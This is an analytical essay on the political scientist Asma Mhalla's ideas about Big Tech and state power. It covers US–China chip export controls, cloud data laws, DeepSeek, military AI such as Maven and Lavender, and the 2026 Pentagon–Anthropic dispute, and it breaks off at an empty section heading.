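# Asma Mhalla on artificial intelligence, state power and the rivalry between the United States and China

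## Who Asma Mhalla is and how she connects technology with power

Asma Mhalla (born 1984) is a French-Tunisian political scientist who studies how technology companies and states share and contest power. She wrote two essays, *Technopolitique* (2024) and *Cyberpunk* (2025), and often comments in the French media on artificial intelligence (AI), social networks and the political role of Elon Musk. She starts from the view that the large American technology companies are no longer ordinary businesses. In her account, they help the United States hold its position against China and also unsettle democracies, including the American one.

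Mhalla grew up in Tunis, studied at ESCP Business School in France and worked in investment banking at BNP Paribas until 2016. She then came to digital policy through the writings of the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, with whom she later collaborated. Seuil's press sheet for her book *Technopolitique* (2024) describes her as a doctor of political studies and a researcher at the Laboratory of Political Anthropology, which two French public institutions, the CNRS and the EHESS, run jointly. She also advises public bodies on technology policy, and in summer 2023 she produced and presented a radio series, *CyberPouvoirs*, for France Inter. In October 2025, Pirić (2025) still described her as a researcher at the laboratory and a lecturer at Sciences Po and the École Polytechnique in *Cyberpunk*, a review of her second book for a Croatian political science journal.

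In *Technopolitique*, Mhalla argues that very fast technologies with both civilian and military uses make every citizen a soldier of sorts, while technology giants and the state grow together into one power with two heads. In her second book, *Cyberpunk*, she argues that this alliance is emptying democracy of its substance and that a new, technological totalitarianism is taking root in the United States. Penguin Random House, which publishes the English edition, says *Cyberpunk* has sold more than 50,000 copies since its French release. Apple Books' page for the book gives a release date of 9 March 2027.

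### Technopolitics and its vocabulary

In *Tecnopolitica*, the Italian edition of her 2024 book, Mhalla traces the word "technopolitics" to English-language writing from about 2010 onwards. It then meant using digital tools, especially social networks, to mobilise citizens and give them more political weight. A protest movement organised on Facebook would be a typical case.

Mhalla uses the word "technopolitics" for the study of large political and ideological systems in which technology plays a part. A scholar using the word in its older sense would ask what protesters can do with Facebook, while Mhalla would ask what kind of power Facebook's owner has acquired and how that power relates to the state's. She wants the field to draw on law, economics, political theory, international relations and history, because she thinks no single discipline can make sense of companies that act in all these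 areas. She also keeps some distance from the established French tradition of criticising technology, and warns against confusing criticism with fear.

Mhalla uses the term "Total Technology" for the idea that technology carries a complete political and ideological project, because of its drive towards unlimited power and control. Her remarks on personal data make this abstract idea more concrete. In an undated interview with the French foreign affairs review Politique Internationale, given after the war in Gaza had begun, she says that the data that companies gather on a person for advertising can also be used to influence votes and steer social and cultural choices.

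Mhalla classes companies as "Big Tech" more for their role in public power than for their size, so the term covers more than the five companies that the French call GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). She rejected that acronym at a hearing before the city of Paris on 28 May 2024. According to the minutes, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et l'information* (2024), she objected that it hides some actors and gives others too much prominence. Her examples of hidden actors were Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence services, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. She considers neither a giant, but she includes both because they shape defence and other core functions of the state.

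Mhalla told Politique Internationale that a "Big State" works closely with Big Tech and, above all, makes massive use of technology to pursue power. As an example of this cooperation, she says some of Microsoft's projects in the United Kingdom have almost become programmes of national importance. She finds the American and Chinese models very similar in their use of technology for power, but her comparison leaves open how far law restrains that use. In the same answer, she distinguishes "techno-authoritarian" states (Russia, China and in some respects India), which push surveillance to the limit, from countries such as France, where safeguards survive.

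"Dual-use" technology has both civilian and military uses, and Mhalla starts from this standard meaning. Her example at the Paris hearing was ChatGPT. She noted that in January 2024 OpenAI quietly removed the ban on military applications from its terms of use. An army might now buy a product that students use for essays, although the product itself had not changed. Mhalla also uses "dual" more broadly. She told Politique Internationale that technologies are dual because they join the public and private spheres, and the individual and society, as well as the civilian and the military. In Paris she went on to speak of "dual" citizens, who enjoy their phones and are also targets through them. In this broader sense, the term means little more than "having two sides" and is too vague to use in export control.

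### The technological shock

Mhalla joins these ideas in what she calls a technological shock to democracy, which has three parts: the targeting of individuals, dual-use technology that works at great speed, and the rise of giant companies. Her accounts at the Paris hearing and in the interview are much the same in substance, but she presents the second part slightly differently. In Paris she made duality the main heading and brought in speed when she turned to war, whereas in the interview she made speed the heading and used duality to explain it.

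Mhalla describes the twentieth century as an age of mass production, mass consumption and mass media, all running from the top down. A government could answer a hostile broadcast with its own. AI makes it possible to address millions of people individually, which she calls mass hyper-personalisation. Someone spreading a false story can show it only to the people most likely to believe it, and the authorities may never see the story they need to rebut. She compares the work of Viginum, the French government service that looks for foreign interference online, to finding a needle in a haystack. She admires Finland's response. By her account, the Finnish government realised that it could not put a police officer behind every citizen, so it tried to renew the national story so that citizens would resist manipulation themselves, starting with public employees who deal with people every day.

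Mhalla is careful about how much she blames AI for disinformation. She told the Paris councillors that disinformation is old propaganda under a new name, and that Russia and China had industrialised it with automated accounts and fake profiles before generative AI arrived. In her view, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not create the distrust that such campaigns exploit, and AI amplifies what is already there. This claim is more modest than her statement to Politique Internationale that the target is reached however small it is, and it seems more defensible. A message can reach people without changing their minds, and she offers no measurement of how often it changes them.

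For Mhalla, speed matters most in war. She asked the Ville de Paris hearing to imagine an officer with thirty years' experience who must decide in real time on a battlefield. The officer will think of five or six courses of action, limited by habit and conviction. A system like the one Palantir has demonstrated might propose eight or nine, including some the officer would miss. But the system can be wrong or biased, people tend to trust machines, and a commander racing an enemy has no time to check every output. So commanders will act on the system's statistical output, she says, and politicians will accept a certain amount of collateral damage. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The numbers are illustrative, and a company's demonstration is weak evidence of how soldiers use the product.

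Mhalla calls the giant companies hybrid entities because they are private firms in law but have political, ideological, geopolitical and military functions in practice. Altman's 2023 world tour, on which he met governments to promote ChatGPT, looked to her like diplomacy. She is troubled by the firms' outdated legal status, not by their hybrid nature as such. That status leaves companies that states rely on for security answerable to markets, to shareholders or only to themselves. She finds promise in an American debate about treating them as common carriers, the legal category for businesses such as railways that must serve the public on equal terms, but admits that the idea would be hard to transfer to other legal systems.

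Together, these points explain why she regards AI as a matter of state power and not only of industrial policy or consumer protection. The state has to defend a public whose members its adversaries can reach individually. Its army wants tools developed in commercial laboratories, and the firms that own those laboratories have their own interests, which may differ from the government's. In the Souveraine Tech interview *L’État n’est plus stratège depuis longtemps*, she defines sovereignty as a people's capacity to determine itself under given political rules. By that definition, dependence on these firms is a political problem even when the supplier is friendly and the service is good.

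Mhalla's case for novelty is that the same few firms provide the platforms for public conversation and supply both government administration and the military, often with versions of the same product. One could accept this and still doubt the word "shock", since armies have long bought from private industry and governments have long depended on companies for telephones and electricity.

### What kind of work this is, and the objections to it

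In the introduction to *Technopolitique*, Mhalla writes that the book offers her own "necessarily subjective" political vision rather than an expert's technical study, and she accepts the risk of being wrong. She told the Paris councillors that she works at the international and sometimes the national level, and had no research to give them on practical applications. Her books are essays in the French tradition rather than reports of fieldwork. They propose a way of seeing their subject and support it with examples.

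Two French reviewers thought *Technopolitique* fell short. The sociologist Dominique Boullier, writing in the online journal AOC on 17 April 2024, found little investigation behind the book and no consistent grounding in economics, technology or international affairs. He also criticised its hyperbolic style, heavy with "hyper", "big" and "meta", and its lack of precise definitions for key words. Irénée Régnauld, writing in the magazine LVSL on 16 May, objected that Mhalla is reluctant to say which people, companies and governments are responsible, and so tells a very general story of "us" against "them".

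Boullier and Régnauld disagree with Mhalla about how to criticise technology well, but neither defends the technology industry. Boullier's 2025 book, reviewed in *La domination par l’IA* (Marshall, 2026), is about technology accelerating faster than societies can understand and regulate it, a worry close to Mhalla's. Régnauld announced his critique on *About Mais où va le Web*, the front page of a blog he has published since 2014, among posts on the social and environmental questions that technology raises.

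Boullier is partly right about definitions. Mhalla does define technopolitics and Total Technology in the opening pages of the book, and her account of a Big State in the interview is clear enough to argue with. But her definitions seldom tell a reader how to decide a case. For example, it is unclear how massive a government's use of technology must be before it counts as a Big State, or whether France would qualify. She also introduces terms faster than she explains them. In the short interview with Politique Internationale alone, she speaks of "hyper-speed", "meta-platforms" and technology that is "ultra-structuring". She is sometimes more restrained. Before the Paris councillors, she declined to go as far as her own subtitle, "how technology makes us soldiers", and settled for at least "cyber-combatants".

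The criticism that Mhalla investigates too little is harder to answer, and her disclaimer only partly addresses it. She can offer a subjective vision without fieldwork, but she still needs to support the factual claims in it. For example, she says that people are using generative AI on the battlefields of Ukraine and Gaza, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out who used which system and with what result.

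Régnauld's complaint about missing names does not fit everything Mhalla has said. The table of contents of *Technopolitique* has a group of headings on Musk. At the Ville de Paris hearing, twelve days after the review appeared, she named Palantir, Anduril, OpenAI and Meta, and rejected the acronym GAFAM because, she said, it makes some actors invisible. But she tends to leave out the details of what the named actors did. She mentions Microsoft's work for the British government without identifying a contract, and Israel's targeting software without naming it. In Paris she spoke of generative AI "like Palantir or whichever one". The definition of Total Technology has a related weakness. It attributes a will to power to technology itself, although a will has to belong to somebody, and it omits the owners, engineers and officials who might hold it.

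Similar complaints followed the second book. Pirić, who works at the EHESS, one of the two institutions behind Mhalla's own laboratory, found that *Cyberpunk* uses "postmodern fascism", "hypermodern fascism" and "neofascism" as if they were synonyms, and "totalitarianism" more as a metaphor than as an analytical category. She too noticed a black-and-white opposition of "us" and "them". Sautter and Cadou (2025), who were more sympathetic in *Cyberpunk et si beau livre*, called the book irritating but indispensable, and criticised its short, crackling sentences and overuse of violent words. Pirić nevertheless recommends it as an introduction for beginners and an early attempt to map changes that are still under way, though she finds it more useful for public debate than for academic research.

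## How chips, cloud services and data give states leverage

Mhalla makes more checkable claims about semiconductors than about most subjects. Edouard Gaudot interviewed her for the *Green European Journal* in November 2022, a month after the Biden administration announced restrictions on chip sales to China. They discussed the restrictions, and Mhalla explained how a component can become an instrument of state power.

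Mhalla starts from the fact that chips have both civilian and military uses, so a government cannot treat them as ordinary goods. A country also cannot easily make the best chips alone. Mhalla describes production as divided among six countries. The United States leads in patents, Taiwan has TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, and South Korea has Samsung. The Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Mainland China designs and makes older generations of chips. She lists Japan without saying what it does, but Japanese firms supply much of the silicon and many of the specialised chemicals. Each country needs what the others make, so a government with authority over one part of production can obstruct a rival that has mastered the rest.

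How much leverage a state gains from controlling a technology depends on whether its rival can find a substitute, a point Mhalla leaves mostly implicit. A country has little to threaten with if its firms have many competitors. ASML, by contrast, has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines.

### One chip, from design to server

The American company Nvidia designs the H200, a processor for AI work, but has no factory of its own, so TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits in many layers by lithography, in which a machine projects patterns of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength can draw smaller features than the light used in older machines. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) lists the H200 among the chips that need EUV, and ASML is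 the only company that makes EUV machines. TSMC then packages the processor with fast memory, a speciality of South Korean firms, and the chip goes into a server.

A Chinese company that wants the computing power of Nvidia's H200 chip can try to buy one, but Washington can refuse Nvidia an export licence. The company can instead design an equivalent and ask TSMC to make it, but American rules also cover foreign factories that use American tools. In 2020 the first Trump administration used those rules to cut Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, off from TSMC. The company can also turn to a Chinese chipmaker, which will want an EUV machine. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), reports that the Dutch government has withheld the licence to export one to China since 2019.

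These refusals take effect at different speeds. Denying a finished chip stops the next purchase but leaves the buyer's existing chips running. Denying an EUV machine can hold back an industry for years. Denying repairs could hurt soonest, because Chinese factories already own many of ASML's older machines. In 2023 the Netherlands, the United States and Japan also restricted some of those older tools. Teer notes that such measures can extend to servicing and spare parts, which could take working Chinese factories offline until their engineers learned to manage without ASML.

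Chinese chipmakers can work around even the block on EUV. In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with phones that used 7-nanometre chips, as Pajot (2025) recalls in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French institute Ifri. A Chinese factory had made the chips with older machines, which can draw finer lines by exposing the same layer several times. This method costs more and produces more defective chips.

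Mhalla's picture of six interdependent countries also makes their power look more equal than it is, because a country can have an indispensable company without being free to decide who buys from it. The Dutch government issues ASML's licences, but EUV machines contain American technology, including the light source, and Washington has pressed for the restrictions. Teer's contacts in the European chip industry expected their companies to comply with future American controls even if the EU objected.

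### The American measures of 2022, and Taiwan

Mhalla sees the American subsidies and export controls of 2022 as parts of one policy. The CHIPS and Science Act pays companies to make chips in the United States, while the controls keep the most valuable technology from China. She calls this protectionism and says it is undoing the globalisation of the chip industry.

Several of her details are wrong. Biden signed the act on 9 August, not at the end of the month. Her figure of $54 billion is about right, but she gives the same figure in euros for the European Chips Act. The European Commission had announced €43 billion in public and private investment for that act, which was still a proposal when she spoke and became law in 2023. These errors don't damage her argument, but they do support the complaint that she is careless with evidence.

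Her comparison of Trump and Biden is only partly right. She says that Biden continued Trump's aggressive policy slightly more politely, and that Trump did not go as far as signing executive orders to block China's development. Trump did sign orders against Chinese companies, including one in November 2020 that barred Americans from investing in firms that the US government linked to the Chinese military. The chip controls of October 2022 were Commerce Department rules, not an executive order. But Biden's restrictions did go further than Trump's, as she says. According to Teer, Trump's first administration banned technology sales to Huawei and related companies and restricted other named Chinese organisations. Biden blocked sales of whole classes of technology to China in general, and by the time he left office these included AI chips, advanced memory, chipmaking equipment and design software.

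Mhalla thinks the policy could become dangerous over Taiwan. She says the island is mainly a territorial question for Beijing, but a Chinese attack would bring down the chip industry's whole supply chain, and American restrictions may raise the tension. She calls this a "security dilemma", the term in international relations for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. She doesn't explain why restricting chips should make Taiwan less safe. One possible reason is that a government already cut off from TSMC's best products has less to lose if the factories stop.

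As evidence, Mhalla says that Mark Liu, whom she calls TSMC's chief executive, threatened to sabotage the company if China invaded. Liu was its chairman, and he made no such threat. He told CNN in the summer of 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. His remark supports her argument better than a sabotage threat would, since it means the factories would be useless to an invader even if nobody had damaged them.

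### Data and the cloud

Governments can gain leverage by withholding chips, while cloud computing gives the United States a way to access other countries' data, because companies and public bodies there keep it on servers run by American firms. In the 2022 interview, Mhalla says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google basically control the French and European cloud market. She says most of the economic value comes from the software and AI that customers use to exploit their data, rather than from storage.

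She correctly says that two American laws, the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enable federal agencies to reach Europeans' personal data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an investigator with a warrant or a similar order can require an American provider to produce data under its control, wherever the provider stores it. FISA concerns foreign intelligence, and when she spoke, its Section 702 allowed agencies to require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person.

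Mhalla attributes the problem to some European data passing through the cloud in America, which understates the CLOUD Act's reach. If a hospital in Lyon keeps its records with an American company in a data centre near Paris, the company still controls them, and an American court can order it to produce them. The hospital can partly protect itself by encrypting the records and keeping the key. Neither law gives American agencies standing access to everything in the cloud. They have to make a demand, and the provider can contest it.

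In the same interview, Mhalla discussed Biden's executive order of October 2022 on data transfers. In 2020 the EU's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, the previous arrangement for sending data from the EU to the United States, because American law gave Europeans' data too little protection. The order added safeguards and a way for Europeans to seek a remedy. Mhalla called it "a very clever text" because it addressed the legal criticism and left American firms' dominance untouched. She also described American law as a weapon that serves American power. "Weapon" is a strong word for an order that also limited what American agencies could do, though the order did help keep the European market open to American firms.

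Other countries can have the same leverage when their companies host foreigners' data. Pajot reports that the app from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sent personal data to servers in China, where a 2017 intelligence law entitles the authorities to obtain it from companies. There were attempts to ban the app in Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan and the United States.

By 2025 Mhalla had turned to what this infrastructure does inside the United States. According to Pirić, *Cyberpunk* describes an effort to make industry a lever of American power again through semiconductors, batteries and defence infrastructure, which draws the technology industry closer to the military. Penguin Random House's summary of the book lists cloud monopolies and AI systems among the means of controlling civil society. In 2022 she had treated the cloud mainly as a tool one state could use against another's citizens.

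### Whether the restrictions spurred China on

In a single sentence of the 2022 interview, Mhalla says that the American restrictions are, paradoxically, pushing China to develop its own capabilities faster. She gives no timetable and does not say that the effort will succeed. The restrictions could therefore have sped up China's efforts and still have done what Washington wanted.

MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that Beijing, facing American export controls, made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective and gave its heaviest support to semiconductors. Huawei also developed its own operating system after American sanctions in 2019 cut off its access to Google's Android, and in 2024 it presented the Mate 70 phone with a new version of that system. The French think tank IRIS (2025) treats this as one example of China building a separate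 technological ecosystem in response to sanctions.

But China wanted self-reliance before Biden's controls. Teer points to "Made in China 2025", an industrial programme already under way when Trump first took office, and MERICS notes that the government had long considered AI capabilities critical. Nobody can observe how much China would have spent without the controls. Mhalla's claim that the controls accelerated the effort fits this record well, but a claim that they caused it would be harder to defend.

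### Whether the controls failed

Many people took the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as proof that the controls had failed. The company claimed that R1 matched leading American models at much lower cost and with far less computing power, according to Bômont and Rühlig's *Challenging US Dominance* (2025). When it presented their brief, the EUISS said that the release called into question Washington's "small yard, high fence" strategy of strictly guarding a narrow set of technologies. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day, the largest such loss on record, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025).

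The low cost is disputed. IRIS's *The Emergence of a Chinese AI Superpower?* (2025) gives a training cost of at most $5.5 million for V3, the model on which R1 is built, against more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Pajot cites a similar figure, $6 million, but explains that it excludes DeepSeek's data centres, payroll and earlier research. A specialist firm claimed that DeepSeek had 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its equipment would have cost $1.6 billion, which Pajot finds more plausible. The two figures could both be right, however, because the first covers running the computers for one model and the second covers acquiring them.

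The sources also disagree about which chips DeepSeek had. IRIS states as fact that it had some H100s, which American rules barred from export to China. Pajot leaves open whether it had them or used the weaker H800. Nvidia, which had its own sales to protect, told Fortune that DeepSeek's work relied on computing that was "fully export control compliant".

Pajot thinks that either story casts doubt on the controls. That seems right if DeepSeek used smuggled H100s, which would show poor enforcement. The H800 is weaker evidence, because Nvidia designed it to fall just below the first American limits and Washington did not ban it until October 2023. DeepSeek's success with that chip would show that clever engineers can do a lot with what the rules permit. In both stories DeepSeek used American chips, so the model is little evidence of China's ability to replace them. Pajot adds that the embargo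 may have limited how good the model could become.

Chips remained as important after DeepSeek released R1, which saves computation by activating only the "expert" parts of the model that a query needs. If such methods had made large stocks of chips unnecessary, American companies should have bought fewer. But Cafetech's *DeepSeek, un an après l'onde de choc* found that a year later the shock had passed and spending had grown, with OpenAI planning to invest more than $1.4 trillion over the following years. According to the OECD's *The Stargate Project* (2026), the data-centre project that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched in the same month as R1 still had a $500 billion commitment and nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity.

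People who assess how far China lags in chipmaking often have a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", a view that supports Nvidia's case for permission to sell there. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire disputes this and points to signs that export controls are working. He worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, so he is defending his former employer's policy.

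Better evidence about chips comes from how hard Chinese companies try to get American ones. They can rent computing power from data centres abroad without bringing the chips into China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reports that Washington suspected DeepSeek of doing this and of buying chips through shell companies.

Pajot found that demand for Nvidia's chips was still surging in China in March 2025, two months after R1 appeared. So more than two years after the October 2022 controls, the effort Mhalla predicted had not yet produced an adequate replacement.

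Chinese models have nevertheless found users in the United States. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, and Pajot ranked R1 as the leading open model of the time, ahead of Meta's Llama 3. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said the company used Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. So the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from making models that a large American business wants to use. This dependence differs from Europe's reliance on American clouds, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers need not send its data to China, and Beijing cannot switch the model off.

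In 2025 the controls ran into a different problem, because China had found parts of the supply chain that other countries could not do without. Mhalla did not foresee this in her 2022 account, although it follows from her own logic. According to Teer, China produces 98% of the world's gallium and 94% of its germanium, and mines 71% of its rare earths. When the second Trump administration raised tariffs and tightened technology controls, Beijing sharply cut its mineral exports, and shortages disrupted American industry. Trump then allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he offered the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee.

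Mhalla described China as making older, lower-value chips in small quantities. Teer's brief shows why low-value products can still give a state leverage. A country can do without the newest AI chips for a while, but its car and weapons factories stop when they run out of rare earths or simple chips. In 2025 American controls were still holding back China's production of advanced chips, but Washington relaxed some of the controls because keeping them had become too damaging.

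### The objection to an "AI cold war"

A review by He and Heeks examined how 62 academic publications and major policy documents use the phrase "AI cold war". Critics cited in the review say the phrase exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms resist regulation and win public money. They also say it encourages the United States and China to militarise AI in response to each other, and draws attention away from all other countries. The criticism about exaggeration is now the most dated. One count in the review gives the United States 61 notable machine-learning models and China 15, but it predates DeepSeek's R1.

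In a 2022 interview, Mhalla describes the rivalry between the United States and China as strategic competition rather than a cold war, and she places China near the bottom of the chip industry. She calls the American approach the more aggressive of the two and supports European rules for American platforms, so she is hardly arguing for the companies. She also finds the American and Chinese uses of technology for power too alike to present the rivalry as a contest between freedom and tyranny.

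The complaint about two players applies better to Mhalla. The supply chain she describes includes six countries, but when she discusses politics she asks which camp Europe will choose, and warns that it could become the prize in a game between China and the United States. Other governments have had more options than choosing a camp. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, have been reluctant to fully support export controls against Chinese companies, according to He and Heeks. South Korea's presidential AI adviser wants the country to have its own capabilities at every stage, from semiconductors to models, and to offer this approach to countries wary of both powers. Southeast Asian governments have made different decisions about Huawei's 5G equipment, depending on how each weighs the economic benefit against the security risk, and have still avoided taking sides.

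## Military AI and the ties between technology companies and the state

Governments guard advanced chips partly because of their military uses. In Mhalla's example at the Ville de Paris hearing, software offers a commander eight or nine courses of action instead of five or six, and the commander is then under pressure to rely on its output because war moves so fast. But nine options take longer to weigh than five, so the extra ones help a hurried commander only if the software also ranks them, in which case the ranking matters more than the number of options.

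In a Palantir promotional video from April 2023, probably the demonstration Mhalla had in mind, an operator asks a chatbot for three ways to attack an enemy unit and sends them up the chain of command. The video does not compare these options with what an experienced officer would have thought of unaided.

### Hyperwar

Mhalla devotes a chapter of *Technopolitique* to "hyperwar", war in which AI speeds up decisions so much that people can no longer control them continuously. She took the term from military writers. In 2017, the retired US Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in a passage quoted in American Security Project's *Hyperwar*.

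OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. A fighter who completes the cycle faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Husain (2021) explains in *AI is Shaping the Future of War* how AI could speed up every stage. Recognition software would find targets in data from millions of sensors. A planning program would divide the battlefield into cells, calculate the balance of forces in each and choose the plan that did the most damage at the lowest cost. Drones would then carry it out. An enemy with human planners could not keep up, which gives every army a reason to automate.

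Husain's evidence includes a simulated dogfight in 2020 in which an AI clearly beat an F-16 pilot, but the program always knew where its opponent was. Husain, who founded a company that sells AI, asks why the United States is not moving faster to "embrace the inevitable". Mhalla is warier, and in one of her chapter's headings she asks whether hyperwar is inevitable. Munger (2026), in *Startupisation militaire*, connects this kind of confidence to Silicon Valley's almost religious faith in data and algorithms, which he thinks now influences the defence economy.

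Hyperwar is also worrying politically, because it could let rulers fight without soldiers, who can refuse orders. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) recalls Hannah Arendt's 1970 warning that an army of robots would let one man destroy anyone he pleased at the press of a button. Arendt thought that rulers ultimately depend on other people's willingness to obey. De Roucy-Rochegonde lists many projects as attempts to do without people on the battlefield, including Replicator, the American programme launched in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems.

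### From Ukraine and Gaza to Iran

Mhalla's answer to Politique Internationale was more careful than her claim in Paris about generative AI in Ukraine and Gaza. In that answer, she said that technology, drones in particular, supports traditional warfare without replacing it. She also said that Israel uses special software for strikes it calls surgical, a description she doubts.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), private companies gave Ukraine AI and big-data tools that combine intelligence with surveillance data. Such tools need not involve generative AI. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports that an Israeli intelligence unit put two AI decision-support systems into use. The best-known Israeli systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Both sort and score existing data, whereas generative AI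 produces new text or images.

Gaza did, however, provide some of the best evidence for Mhalla's argument about trust. In a report published in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, and that the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, people did defer to the machine as Mhalla feared, but haste in battle can't explain the number of civilian deaths the army allowed, because commanders had set it beforehand.

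Her remark about OpenAI is accurate but incomplete. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that until 10 January 2024 the company's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then dropped the general military ban without announcing it, but still barred customers from developing or using weapons. A spokesperson said the company wanted to be able to discuss national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous to help run a weapons platform and claim no part in the weapon. In Suchman's view, the remaining weapons ban meant less than it seemed to, which supports Mhalla's reading.

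Two years later, the evidence of generative AI in war was much firmer. GZERO Media (2026) says that Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, had been part of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System since July 2025, and that the military could process five times as many targets a day with such models. Palantir supplies Maven. EGIC's *A remodelled war at scale* reports that American forces used Maven to identify more than 1,000 Iranian-linked targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Dawn reports 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds, and says this pace would be impossible with traditional planning.

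That last claim goes too far, since American forces hit hundreds of targets in a day in Iraq in 2003, using lists prepared in advance. The fivefold increase is more worrying, because if the number of officers checking targets stays the same, each target gets a fifth of the attention. EGIC adds that automated tools estimate collateral damage, so a commander may depend on software for the number that Mhalla expects politicians to accept. The Pentagon has also sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing civilian harm, according to the Brennan Center, and the speed of the war did not require those cuts.

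This is still short of hyperwar as Allen and Husain define it. Dawn describes the systems as recommending targets, which leaves a person to approve the strike, but the published figures don't show how long that person has to decide.

### The functional continuum

Armies get most of these systems from companies. Mhalla had described the dependence this creates before generative AI became a military product. Her Souveraine Tech interview took place while the EU was still preparing its main laws on digital platforms. The interviewer asked whether states were turning into platforms or platforms were taking over public powers. She preferred to describe a "functional continuum", in which states and private platforms carry out public functions together.

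In Mhalla's explanation, a state with little money and few technical staff hires a company to build and run a service. The company regards the state as one market among others, and the state needs the company again next time because it never learned to do the work itself. A domestic supplier can create this dependence as easily as a foreign one. Mhalla also said that the degree of entanglement varies from case to case, a qualification that is easy to miss in her later work. *Technopolitique* places the continuum in a chapter on "total information", next to headings on counter-insurgency and targeted surveillance, so by 2024 the idea covered more than procurement.

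Ukraine fits the earlier description closely. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's armed forces could not manage essential intelligence tasks with their own software and hardware, and accepted help from private technology companies. The companies also tried to influence what intelligence the army should want. This goes beyond Mhalla's account, because an army that relies on companies to define its needs is badly placed to judge what they supply.

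Mhalla's description of these companies changed over time. In the Souveraine Tech interview, she called GAFAM, an acronym she later rejected, the "armed wings" of the United States in its struggle with China. Her publisher, Seuil, applied the same phrase to American, Chinese and Russian companies in its 2024 press sheet, but also described the American giants as disruptive to democracy. By then Mhalla was calling them hybrid entities. She told Politique Internationale that they had become key suppliers to the state apparatus, and that people listened to Elon Musk as they would to a ruler. "Hybrid" is the better description because an armed wing would not be expected to disagree with the state it serves.

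### When a supplier says no

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, according to Fortune's *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic was the first of the four approved for classified networks, where it worked with Palantir. Up to this point the companies and the state were cooperating much as Mhalla describes.

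In early January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the military used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, so Anthropic apparently had to rely on another company to find out how the military had used its model.

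The Pentagon was also changing its terms. According to BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, a strategy released on 9 January required contractors' models to be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and neither side gave way. Harvey's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* (2026) recounts that at the end of February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security". Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* had earlier reported that such a label would keep Anthropic's products out of government even when another contractor supplied them, and could cripple its business with other companies.

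The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was shocked to discover how much his department relied on the company, according to Fortune (2026). Before the break, an official conceded to Axios that the military would need an "orderly replacement". PAX's *When algorithms go to war* notes reports that Claude was used in Iran as well as in Venezuela, even though the Pentagon had dropped the company.

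The dispute between Anthropic and the government over Claude is poor evidence that company and state act as one. The government wanted to decide how to use the model, and Anthropic wanted to keep some uses off limits. The companies did not act as one either. Palantir had brought Claude into the classified system, and Anthropic's competitors stood to gain from Claude's removal. PAX expects the Pentagon's generative AI contracts with Alphabet, OpenAI and SpaceX to grow significantly.

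Earlier disputes followed a similar pattern. In June 2025, days after Musk left his post in the administration, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Each man could hurt the other because the government and SpaceX were mutually dependent. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had relaxed moderation on Meta's platforms and, as Pirić recalls, welcomed the new administration as a "cultural tipping point". The government still took Meta to court in April to force it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November.

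### How similar the American and Chinese models are

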